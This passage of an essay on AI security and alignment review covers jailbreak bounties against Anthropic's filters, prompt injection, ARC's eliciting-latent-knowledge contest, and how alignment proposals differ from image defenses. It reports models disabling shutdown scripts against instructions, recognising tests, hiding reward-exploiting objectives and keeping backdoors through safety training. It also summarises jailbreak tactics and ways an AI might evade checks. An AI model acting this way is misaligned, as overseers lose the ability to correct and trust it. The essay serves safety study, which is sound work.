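Separating trusted from untrusted text does not help against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and the answer itself is harmful. Anthropic has instead built filters for a narrow range of subjects, mainly chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, et al., 2025) describes a system with one filter that checks what the user types and another that checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained the filters on them.

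The team invited outsiders to attack a prototype of its filters for rewards of up to $15,000. The goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one in an estimated 4,720 hours, although some participants extracted some harmful information. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The team then trained a version that used less compute and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, of which 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without the filters. Nasr and colleagues later criticized this kind of fixed test.

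Anthropic's post announcing the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), also reports the results of a public test that February. The filters held for five days. Over the next two, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, one using a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attacked the two-filter design again and found two general weaknesses. Attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a filter that had not seen the question. The team replaced the two filters with one that reads the question and answer together, then reduced the computation it needed in two further steps.

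| System | Attackers' effort | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 4,720 hours | None |
| Public test, February 2025 | About 3,700 hours, 339 people | One, plus one borderline case |
| Two-filter design, attacked again | 695,000 queries | Four, after 27 hours each on average |
| Filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 queries | One, after 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 queries | None in the bounty program, but outside experts found some |
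| Final version, 2026 | Over 1,700 hours | None |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the claim for the prototype is stronger. For the prototype, no method reached even half an unprotected model's level of detail on all ten questions. For the last two versions, Cunningham and colleagues report only that no participant's method matched that level of detail on every question.

The numbers of successful attacks are also small. Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 serious vulnerabilities in the two-filter design and 2 in the filter that reads both sides, and report that the new filter's rate per query was 2.2 times lower. If the two systems were equally weak, a gap at least this favorable to the new filter would occur by chance about one time in four. The experts who broke the two-stage version needed substantial effort and automated tools, which suggests that a determined group could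 break the final one too.

The drawbacks shrank more clearly. The 2025 filters increased refusals by about 4 in every 1,000 conversations and required 23.7% more computing. The final version flags about 1 conversation in 2,000 and probably requires closer to 1% more computing.

Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's first test counted only universal jailbreaks, because a method that worked on some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to make the weapons the test covered, and could not tell which answers were wrong. Their standard is reasonable for weapons that take many steps to make but poor where a single answer can do the harm, so the results do not show that jailbreaks in general are under control.

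Anthropic's filters are larger models with a narrower subject, which may be why they lasted longer than the four that Nasr and colleagues defeated, but attackers also had to meet a much stricter standard of success. Sharma and colleagues withheld some details of their system to protect it, so outside attackers knew less than Kerckhoffs's principle assumes. Rando and colleagues worry about this trend because complicated, partly secret systems can protect users while making it hard for outsiders to test the developers' claims.

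Anthropic can at least repair a filter for all its users at once, which the makers of Glaze could not do for pictures already online. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also pays for universal jailbreaks against the filters now in service. Much as in an ordinary software bounty, a participant earns money for a break the company can use, without having to write a paper about it.

### Whether prompt injection can be solved

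In December 2025 David C wrote that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated as SQL injection can be. He advised companies to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" it. Later that month OpenAI called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", comparing it to scams aimed at people. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

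OpenAI is nevertheless trying to make attacks rarer. It trained a language model to attack its browser agent. The attacker can test each idea in a simulator and see the agent's full reasoning before choosing a final version. It found strategies that had not come up in the company's tests with people, and OpenAI used them to train a more resistant agent. Nasr and colleagues recommend strong automated attacks of this kind. OpenAI may have little choice but to keep finding and fixing flaws this way, since a browser agent is useful largely because it can do almost anything a person can do on the web. The company also advises people to give the agent narrow tasks and keep it logged out of accounts it doesn't need.

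Guidance for companies now puts more weight on limiting access. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes advice published in September by specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organization. They want ordinary software, rather than the model, to check every tool call and block whatever the company has not expressly allowed. They also warn against giving one agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send messages out, because an attacker could then use an injection to make the agent leak the data.

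How much to rely on human approval is still in dispute. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) reports that at an October event, Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection said a person must always be involved. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies had the staff for this and preferred to give AI agents very few privileges and monitor them continuously.

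David C fears that companies will adopt these precautions too late. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on vulnerable databases, and it took a decade of breaches before safer methods became normal. He advises companies not to use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

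## Builder-breaker review of alignment proposals

The researchers who broke defenses for image classifiers and chatbots could run those defenses. But many alignment proposals concern AI systems that nobody has built yet, so reviewers have to look for failures by reasoning about how such a system might behave. They took this habit partly from computer security, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did much to bring it to alignment research.

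### The security mindset

In the fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky divides what Bruce Schneier calls the security mindset into two skills. The easier one, ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking each of them. The harder one is noticing which of your own assumptions might be false and redesigning the system so that it doesn't need them.

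His example is a file of passwords. An ordinarily paranoid programmer encrypts the file and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. But the computer has to decrypt the passwords to check them, so an attacker may be able to trick it into doing so. Hiding seven keys in seven places adds little, because someone who can read the whole disk gets them all. A better designer stores only a one-way hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. To check a login, the computer hashes what the user types and compares the results. Reading the file then doesn't reveal the passwords unless they are easy to guess.

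Yudkowsky wants developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking, to work this way. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to improve dangerously fast overnight while nobody was watching, he answered that developers shouldn't have to guess the speed. He said the system should stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, which protects people whether the improvement takes a month or a millisecond.

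He also argues that the danger doesn't require a human attacker. Random testing may never reach the rare inputs that make a program misbehave, but any process that searches for unusual results may find one.

In the sequel, Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a security professional says it is "considered traditional and wise" in her field for everyone to look for reasons a new idea might fail. She thinks the same caution may apply to any complex system under strong optimization. A commenter who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy objected that banks lose some money to fraud every year and reasonably decline to pay for elaborate precautions. The objection is fair for banks, which can absorb a loss and adjust, but Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere that a mistake with a sufficiently powerful AI may leave nobody able to correct it.

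*Security mindset*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong, distinguishes finding holes in a system from building a strong argument that the system is secure, based on few assumptions that are each nearly certain. Yudkowsky cared most about building the argument, but finding holes is easier to turn into a procedure.

### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out such a procedure for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI's predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

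Some action sequences look good only because they tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the AI to report such information.

ARC treats the search for a training strategy as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail. The builder says what a good result would look like in that world, and the breaker describes a bad result that the same training could produce instead. The builder may reply that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or that training would lead to the good result after all. If this reply fails, the builder needs a new strategy. A single story is enough to defeat a strategy, even if it is unlikely, as long as it is consistent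 and physically possible.

The first proposal adds a component called the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault and anyone can tell what happened. The builder hopes it will also answer honestly in cases too complicated for people to follow.

In the breaker's world, the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, networks of facts in which the probability of each fact depends on the facts linked to it. The good reporter, called the direct translator, reads the predictor's own facts and puts them into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The bad reporter, called the human simulator, uses only the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would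 conclude.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training, because people can tell what happened in all those cases. If there are 1,000 questions, both score 1,000. If people label ten of them wrongly, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and still scores 1,000, while the direct translator scores 990. Later, when the AI finds a way to tamper that no person could detect, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce, and they reject the strategy for that reason.

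The builder then asks a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results. Suppose the operator exploits one of a hundred software flaws, while the observers think of only three others. A reporter that imitates the observers gets some training questions wrong. The breaker then proposes a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter answers the training questions correctly but still misses an attack based on physics that no person understands.

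Christiano and colleagues want alignment methods to work in the worst case for two main reasons. A method that works on AI of roughly human ability may fail soon afterward, leaving too little time to find another. Focusing on the worst case also lets them test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to try one in practice. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

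### Paying builders whose proposals fail

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid other people to play the builder. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win $5,000 to $50,000 without solving the problem, but it had to survive every counterexample ARC had already published, so that the breaker would need a new one. In the first round, 25 people entered and eight of them shared $70,000, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

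ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000 (Alignment Research Center, *ELK prize results*). Nobody won the $50,000 prize, which ARC had offered for a proposal that it had not already considered and that was either especially promising or required a new idea to break.

One winner, Sam Marks, used the idea that an honest reporter's answers should change smoothly. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera showing the diamond in place. The first attempt takes one second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. The tenth takes about two milliseconds, so the screen goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. A direct translator's answers barely change between the ninth and tenth attempts, while a human simulator's switch from "stolen" to "safe". Marks therefore wanted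 to penalize reporters whose answers jump when the world has barely changed.

The usual way to measure that is by changes in the predictor's internal state. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that represents the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would change abruptly too.

Other entrants wanted to detect a human simulator by its resemblance to a program that predicts human behavior. ARC answered that an obfuscated human simulator would escape detection. Obfuscation, an idea from cryptography, means scrambling a program so that it still works but people can't learn how from its code.

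The organizers wrote that several entries contained ideas or counterexamples new to them, but that most explored approaches they had already considered. They had underestimated how much the entries would overlap. They also admitted that they made many fuzzy judgments and applied slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest.

Security research usually rewards people who break systems. In its contest, ARC instead paid builders for proposals that it then broke. But ARC also supplied the counterexamples and judged whether they worked, so a builder who thought a scenario was far-fetched could not appeal to an outside judge.

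### A break that nobody can run

A break in this game is an argument about a system that may never exist. Carlini and Tramèr could give others a program that removed Glaze's protection, but ARC's breaker can only describe a predictor and ask whether the description makes sense. ARC said that such failures "may or may not come up in practice." Holden Karnofsky, who entered the contest and encouraged others to enter in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, called the setting a "contrived hypothetical situation."

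ARC's rules gave some protection against empty arguments. A counterexample counted only if the AI gave a clearly wrong answer to a plain question and had the information to answer it correctly. Either side could leave details vague if it was able to fill them in when asked, much as mathematicians do with informal proofs.

Even a sound counterexample shows only that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, not how often it would fail. ARC did keep rough track of how much the breaker had to assume. It gave full prizes to entries whose counterexamples required a further pessimistic assumption about the world, and only honorable mentions to some that it could break without one. This measure is a little like the security margin in cipher competitions, though nobody can express it in bits.

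Security researchers often ask for a proof of concept, a working demonstration of a claimed flaw, rather than accepting an argument alone. In a 2023 LessWrong post, a pseudonymous writer called lc recommended this custom, arguing that people remember warnings that came true and forget the ones that didn't, so experts can gain a reputation for foresight by listing everything that might go wrong. The demand is reasonable for claims about existing systems, but applying it to future systems would exclude the failures ARC worries about most, because a demonstration might come too late to help.

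### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, thought that alignment researchers should not have borrowed the security mindset. In a 2023 post responding to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky, he argued that machine learning tolerates changes that would ruin a cipher or a rocket. For example, people can swap neighboring layers of a language model with little loss in performance, or double its size and find that it trains better. In his view, researchers in such a field do well to use methods that mostly work, even when they know of cases where the methods fail.

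Pope's main argument was that a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time will keep doing so, because the training process doesn't search for ways to defeat it. By contrast, if a security measure stops 99% of new attacks, attackers move to the remaining 1% and the measure soon stops almost nothing. He granted that users attack chatbots after release, but pointed out that ChatGPT does not try to jailbreak itself.

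Defenders of the analogy replied that jailbreaks show how hard it is to make a model do only what its developers want. Some also said that the case for caution had always rested on arguments about AI itself rather than on the analogy. They pointed to the difficulty of stating exactly what people want and to the reasons a capable system would have to seek power, whatever its goal.

A search for highly rated behavior can find the same flaws an attacker would, without any hostile intent. In 2017, Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp an object by rewarding it when people watching short videos judged that it was succeeding. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this instance by adding lines to the scene to help people judge depth, but the general problem remained.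 The AI in ARC's vault example has the same problem because it also picks whatever looks best on camera.

Whether Pope's 99% is good enough also depends on what happens in the other 1% of cases. If developers train 50 powerful systems and each independently has a 1% chance of ending up with bad values, the chance of at least one failure is about 40%. That may be acceptable if people can notice and correct the failure. Pope is probably right that one conceivable failure is a poor reason to discard a training method, but his argument is much weaker when an AI searches for whatever a fallible judge will approve.

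### Experiments on models with known secrets

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) continued with theory. Later in 2022 it released a paper on the "presumption of independence" and called an open problem about it central to ARC's approach. The presumption is that two facts are unrelated unless there is a known reason to connect them. ARC hoped to use it to work out why the diamond normally appears on camera, and then raise an alarm whenever the diamond appears for a different reason.

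Other groups tested the problem on existing models. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, introduces its work in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI trained language models to answer certain questions wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained a simple classifier to read the right answer from a model's internal activity. On questions harder than those it was trained on, the best classifier closed about 75% of the gap between the model's truthful and untruthful performance on a standard measure.

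The experiment resembles ARC's first proposal, which was also to train on easy questions in the hope of getting honest answers to harder ones. ARC rejected that proposal because of one possible failure. A similar method worked fairly well here, but Mallen and colleagues had planted a simple error and knew the right answers. Their models had no knowledge that people lacked, so the experiment did not test the situation in ARC's counterexample.

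In a 2025 study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers and to conceal this, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. Anthropic has also measured how often a model with such a hidden objective mentions it under automated questioning, using 100 runs at each stage of training. Anyone with the models can repeat measurements like these, but they cover only the kinds of hidden objective that researchers know how to train into a model.

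Some researchers now divide the work between theory and experiment. One proposal for supervising very capable AI is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. In 2020, after trials with human debaters, Beth Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could win with a long argument whose flaw neither side could locate. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed new rules that avoid this problem under certain assumptions.

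Also in 2025, Marie Buhl, Irving and others at the UK's AI Security Institute sketched an argument that a company could use to justify relying on an AI trained by debate. It has four parts:

- The AI has become good at debate.
- An AI that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- It will stay that way while in use.
- Its work can tolerate some errors.

Developers could check the first part largely by experiment, while the second needs theory that a breaker can attack. In ARC's game, one consistent story of failure is enough to reject a proposal. But the second part claims only that the AI is mostly honest, so a breaker would have to show that errors would be common or that a single error could do serious damage.

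## How alignment proposals differ from adversarial-example defenses

Nicholas Carlini fears that alignment researchers will repeat the history of his own field. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2024 talk to alignment researchers, he said that researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in about ten years but had made very limited progress on a task that any five-year-old can do. To demonstrate, he broke a defense that a leading security conference had published that year. The defended classifier got 92% of ordinary images right. Its designers' own attack raised accuracy to 100% on the images tested, which should have warned them that the attack was going the wrong way. Carlini changed one character of code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

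Alignment proposals differ from image defenses in at least six ways, and reviewers who borrow habits from adversarial machine learning have to account for these differences.

### Whether anything is searching for failures

An attacker of an image classifier searches for inputs that fool it. An alignment method has to handle whatever AI the training produces, and that AI may not be searching for anything. This was Quintin Pope's main reason for rejecting the security mindset. If he is right, reviewers should ask how often a training method fails and give little weight to a single far-fetched failure.

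Carlini uses an attacker to estimate the worst case. He argued in his talk that if someone who is trying hard cannot make a model deceive its users, it won't happen by chance either. This is a good reason to be reassured when strong attacks fail, but a successful attack is much weaker evidence about what will happen by chance. An image classifier can cope well with random noise and still fail against an attacker. Someone who breaks a proposal and wants to predict accidents has to explain how the bad input would arise without an attacker.

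Training itself may find the flaws, as it did for the robot that only appeared to grasp an object. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, points out that most alignment methods use helper models to train or check the main one, and training can exploit the helpers' flaws. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, a helper learns to predict which answers people prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the helper scores highly, including any that it overrates.

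The essay rates several methods by how easily the main system could exploit its helper and how much it would gain by doing so. The ratings are the writers' own judgments.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned model of human preferences | Medium | High | High |
| Human oversight with AI assistance, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
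| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools that only inspect the system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation rewards a system only for matching human examples, so the system gains little by fooling anyone. However, its skill also stops at about the human level. Iterated distillation and amplification starts with an imitator, lets it answer harder questions by asking copies of itself smaller ones, and trains a new model on the results. The copies have an incentive to avoid questions that would confuse them, but a model is well placed to exploit its own weaknesses, and one bad answer could spread through the whole tree of questions.

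Alignment proposals need a different kind of attack from adversarial-example defenses. A reviewer should work out what each method rewards, and search hardest for failures where it rewards fooling the helper.

A search for inputs that fool a classifier may not have to go far. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and followed the gradient until a classifier gave a class such as "cat" a probability above 90%, then counted the independent directions in which the resulting images varied. Natural images of a given class in CIFAR-10 vary in about 10 directions, but the images the network classified as cats varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available. When they repeated the experiment with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, a caption of typed gibberish gave about the same result as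 a real one.

A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost every image. In a simplified model, where the accepted images form an ellipsoid, the distance from a random image to the set falls from about 22 to about 7 as the set gains dimensions. A distance of 7 is still four times the largest change allowed by the usual limit of 8 color steps. The model explains why extra dimensions make attacks easier, but not why tiny changes are enough.

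The better evidence comes from 18 real networks. The more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, but even the best were far from the dimension of natural images. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for alignment and warn that getting good behavior on every possible input may be even harder. Their results support the worry about training more than the worry about accidents, because they had to run a search from each noise image to reach the set.

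The AI itself may also search for weaknesses in an alignment proposal. *AI safety mindset*, an article on the alignment reference site Arbital, compares configuring a smarter-than-human AI so that it doesn't become adversarial to designing a cipher against an intelligent opponent. The article also says to avoid ever facing a superhuman adversary, a rule that has no strong counterpart in computer security and is quoted in the LessWrong post *useful does not mean secure*. By this rule, a reviewer should reject a proposal that depends on outwitting the AI, even if nobody can say how the AI would win.

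Experiments on current models give some reason to take this seriously. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading language models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. The 2026 International AI Safety Report said such behavior had become more common. Also in 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. Some models disabled the shutdown script so they could finish, sometimes after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

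Neither finding shows that a model was plotting against its developers. The models in the shutdown experiment may have learned from training that finishing the task matters most, and a model that recognizes a test may still behave as it would outside one. But if a model can recognize tests, its good behavior during them is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed. His argument is about the training process, so it doesn't justify reviewing a method less strictly if that method has to keep working on a capable AI after training.

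### Who moves last

An attacker sees an ordinary defense in its finished form before choosing how to attack it. Nasr and colleagues recall that when developers first tried to stop a chatbot from browsing the web by adding "browsing: disable" to its instructions, users soon typed "browsing: enable".

The developers of an AI can often move last, because they can inspect it, change its training data, retrain it or discard it. Security teams don't have this control over attackers. The FAR.AI essay explains why a single final check would be hard to fool. The AI may know only roughly what the check will be, and it can't practice against it. If the check reads the AI's weights, the AI has at best indirect control over what the check finds. Reviewers can reasonably hold such a check to a lower standard than resistance to an attacker with full knowledge and unlimited attempts.

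But the advantage shrinks whenever developers use the check to decide what to do next. If they stop a training run that fails, adjust the settings and try again, they are selecting for systems that pass. The essay compares this to researchers who keep adjusting a model until it does well on a test set they were supposed to use once. Suppose every system a company trains has a dangerous flaw, and the check misses it 5% of the time. If the attempts are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will pass, even though nobody meant to deceive anyone.

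A breaker can therefore attack both the check and the procedure for using it. A proposal should state how often developers may consult the check, what they will do after a failure, and whether they will reserve another check that has not influenced training.

Developers also lose the last move when they release the system. A company that runs its own model can still change it, but one that publishes the weights cannot take them back, and other people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Some researchers are trying to build models that resist this retraining. Rando and colleagues note that such a defense must withstand changes to the model's weights, and that a model often has about a thousand times as many weights as an input has numbers. This difference is no reason to review proposals for published models less strictly.

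### What counts as a failure

Some adversarial-example defenses make it possible to prove, for a given image, that the classifier's label will stay the same under every change up to a stated size. Alignment proposals aim to make an AI do what its developers intended, which has no such limit, so there is no exact property to prove.

Carlini doesn't know how to write a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise. Even that function would not be enough for an automated attack, which also has to measure whether it is getting closer to success. Researchers usually substitute the probability that the answer begins with words like "Sure, here is how to build a bomb." This sometimes works, but a model that resists the attack may still give the instructions when someone asks in another way.

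It is not even clear which attacks count as valid. For example, a model may produce harmful text when a user types it and asks the model to repeat it, but Rando and colleagues point out that this reveals no meaningful weakness.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) describes a related confusion in benchmark scores. Some benchmarks count it as a security failure when an attack gets a model to reproduce copyrighted text. But the developer may never have trained the model to avoid this, and the model might do it without any attack. A low score would then reflect the developer's choice about what the model should do, rather than how well the model keeps to that choice under attack, which the benchmark was meant to measure. The researchers recommend measuring each kind of harm separately and doing more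 work on small problems with measurable goals. They also promised to revisit their argument after a year or more and invited others to challenge it.

A reviewer of an alignment proposal can ask for a narrower claim that somebody could refute. "This method makes the AI honest" is hard to refute because people can disagree about what honesty means. "An AI trained this way will report any change it makes to its own monitoring software" is easier to attack, and a successful attack would be informative. Attacking a proposal with a vague goal therefore differs from attacking an adversarial-example defense, and may start with the wording of the claim.

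Researchers risk choosing problems because they are easy to state, as happened with tiny changes to CIFAR-10 images. Schwinn and colleagues partly account for this by presenting narrow problems as a complement to broader assessments. Carlini also warns against choosing problems that are too broad. He told the alignment researchers "you're going to lose" if their method can succeed only by also solving adversarial examples.

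Reviewers also don't need a complete definition of good behavior to recognize an obvious failure. ARC's contest counted only clearly wrong answers to plain questions as failures, and most people would agree that an AI had failed if it emptied its owner's bank account. The lack of a specification makes it harder to prove that a method works, but is less of an obstacle to proving that it fails.

### Whether anyone can check the break

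Anyone can confirm in seconds that a classifier has mislabeled an altered photo of a cat as guacamole. Carlini says he can tell within two days whether a new defense for image classifiers works, because the procedure that trains a network can also be used to attack it. This surprised him as a security researcher, since no similar procedure finds all the bugs in a compiled C++ program. He doubts that anyone can judge a language-model defense as reliably. Defending language models may turn out to be easier, because text offers far fewer possible inputs than images do, but he worries that nobody would be able to tell if someone had succeeded.

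Schwinn and colleagues note that evaluators of image defenses can spot a faulty test because an attack with no limits should always succeed. This check doesn't work on chatbots, where even unlimited automated attacks often fail without a lot of human help. *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, 2023) asked whether attack techniques could test alignment at all. In another 2023 paper, Carlini and colleagues built test cases where they could prove by brute force that a harmful input existed, and found that the standard automated attacks on text usually missed it.

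These difficulties concern models that people can run. A story about a future system may also be wrong about how that system would work, which is a reason to give any single story less weight and to ask breakers what they are assuming about the AI. But if nobody can check the breaker's account of how a future AI would cheat, nobody can check the builder's account of how it would be honest either, so uncertainty about the break does not make the method safe.

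Sometimes researchers can test part of a story on an existing system that already has the relevant property. Many people had assumed that AI would become robust as it became more capable. Tony Wang and others, some of them at FAR.AI, tested this on KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any person. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, since its whole purpose is to beat opponents. They trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version in 97% of games. According to the FAR.AI essay, results in Go may not carry over to other settings. Still, the experiment showed that superhuman skill is not enough to make a system robust, and others could check the result.

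Builder-breaker review could use such experiments more. After a breaker describes how a proposal might fail, the two sides could agree on which part of the story they can test on an existing model, and leave the rest as argument.

### Failures that nobody can undo

The image defenses that failed between 2017 and 2020 were mostly research prototypes, so breaking them harmed few people. When a tool in public use such as Glaze is broken, artists cannot recall the pictures they have already posted with it. An alignment method may one day be all that prevents a powerful AI from doing something irreversible. An AI that escaped human control could do far more harm than a broken image defense, and might also stop people from repairing the damage.

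Suppose that relying on a flawed alignment method would do a thousand times as much harm as delaying a sound one. Reviewers who want to minimize expected harm should then hold a method back if its chance of being flawed is greater than about 0.1%. Ordinary testing can rarely show that the chance is that low, so reviewers would have good reason to ask skilled people to attack the method hard, even if all the other differences between alignment proposals and adversarial-example defenses supported looser review.

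But delaying an alignment method may not delay the AI. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, discuss the "safety tax", which is what developers give up to make a system safe, often some performance. Their extreme example is building only AI as weak as that of 2010. This would prevent catastrophe if everyone complied, but hardly anyone would, because stronger AI is so useful. If a company will release its system anyway, a new method with a 5% chance of disaster is better than an existing one with a 10% chance, even if someone has found a flaw in the new method.

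Reviewers should therefore weigh a known hole heavily when the decision is whether to build or release a dangerous system at all. When developers have already decided to go ahead and are choosing between methods, the size of the hole matters more than its existence.

Breakers should also concentrate on failures that people could not recover from. The FAR.AI essay suggests a standard that would tolerate an AI that others could permanently trick into giving up 10% more in every trade. It would also tolerate the AI losing most of its resources, provided the loss was temporary and the attackers eventually ran out of tricks. By this standard, a break matters only if it could lead to catastrophe, so breakers would have to show how the first mistake could grow into one.

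Even so, the essay's writers put the chance of meeting the standard before AI transforms society at only 20%, with a 45% chance of meeting it afterward and a 35% chance of never meeting it. They therefore favored research on alignment methods that would keep working even if some of the AI models those methods relied on were vulnerable.

### How much an imperfect layer is worth

Several imperfect safeguards can together protect people very well against ordinary accidents, which, unlike attackers, do not adapt to them. Nuclear plants rely on this approach, called defense in depth. Dung and Mai consider it a better model for AI safety than the search for one perfect method because they doubt that any single method can be reliable enough.

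The benefit of combining safeguards depends on how often they fail together. One safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent and harm requires all ten to fail. If all ten always fail together, the risk is 10%, the same as with only one of them. Between these extremes, the risk is at least the probability of any situation that defeats all ten, so if such a situation comes up 1% of the time, the risk is at least 1%.

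In a theoretical analysis they call exploratory, Dung and Mai examined seven alignment methods and seven general ways they could fail. They tentatively concluded that the methods share many failure modes, though they also differ noticeably. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave whenever a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Reinforcement learning, further training on examples of good behavior and adversarial training all failed to remove the behavior reliably, so counting them as three independent safeguards would have overstated the protection they gave.

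A break is therefore not enough reason to reject a proposal that claims to be only one layer of defense. Researchers who attack these methods would do more good by looking for a single situation that defeats several at once. Reviewers should also be more lenient toward a weak method that fails for unusual reasons. Suppose the existing safeguards all fail together in 1% of cases. Adding a method that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons cuts the risk to about 0.3%, while adding one with the same weakness as the others leaves it at 1%, however reliable that method is otherwise.

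Not every method can serve as an extra layer. Dung and Mai note that debate and iterated amplification assume that an AI learns its skills and its alignment in the same process, whereas many other methods adjust a model that already has most of its skills. They also see value in keeping some methods in reserve. For example, if AI systems began to seriously resist shutdown, developers could switch to training that made this less likely.

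The calculation fails against an opponent who can study all the layers. Carlini and Wagner evaded detectors of adversarial images by attacking the detector and the classifier together. An AI trying to get past its safeguards could do much the same, so its success against one would no longer be independent of its success against the next. A builder who defends a proposal as "one layer among many" should say which failures it catches that the other layers miss, and whether it would still catch them if the AI knew about it.
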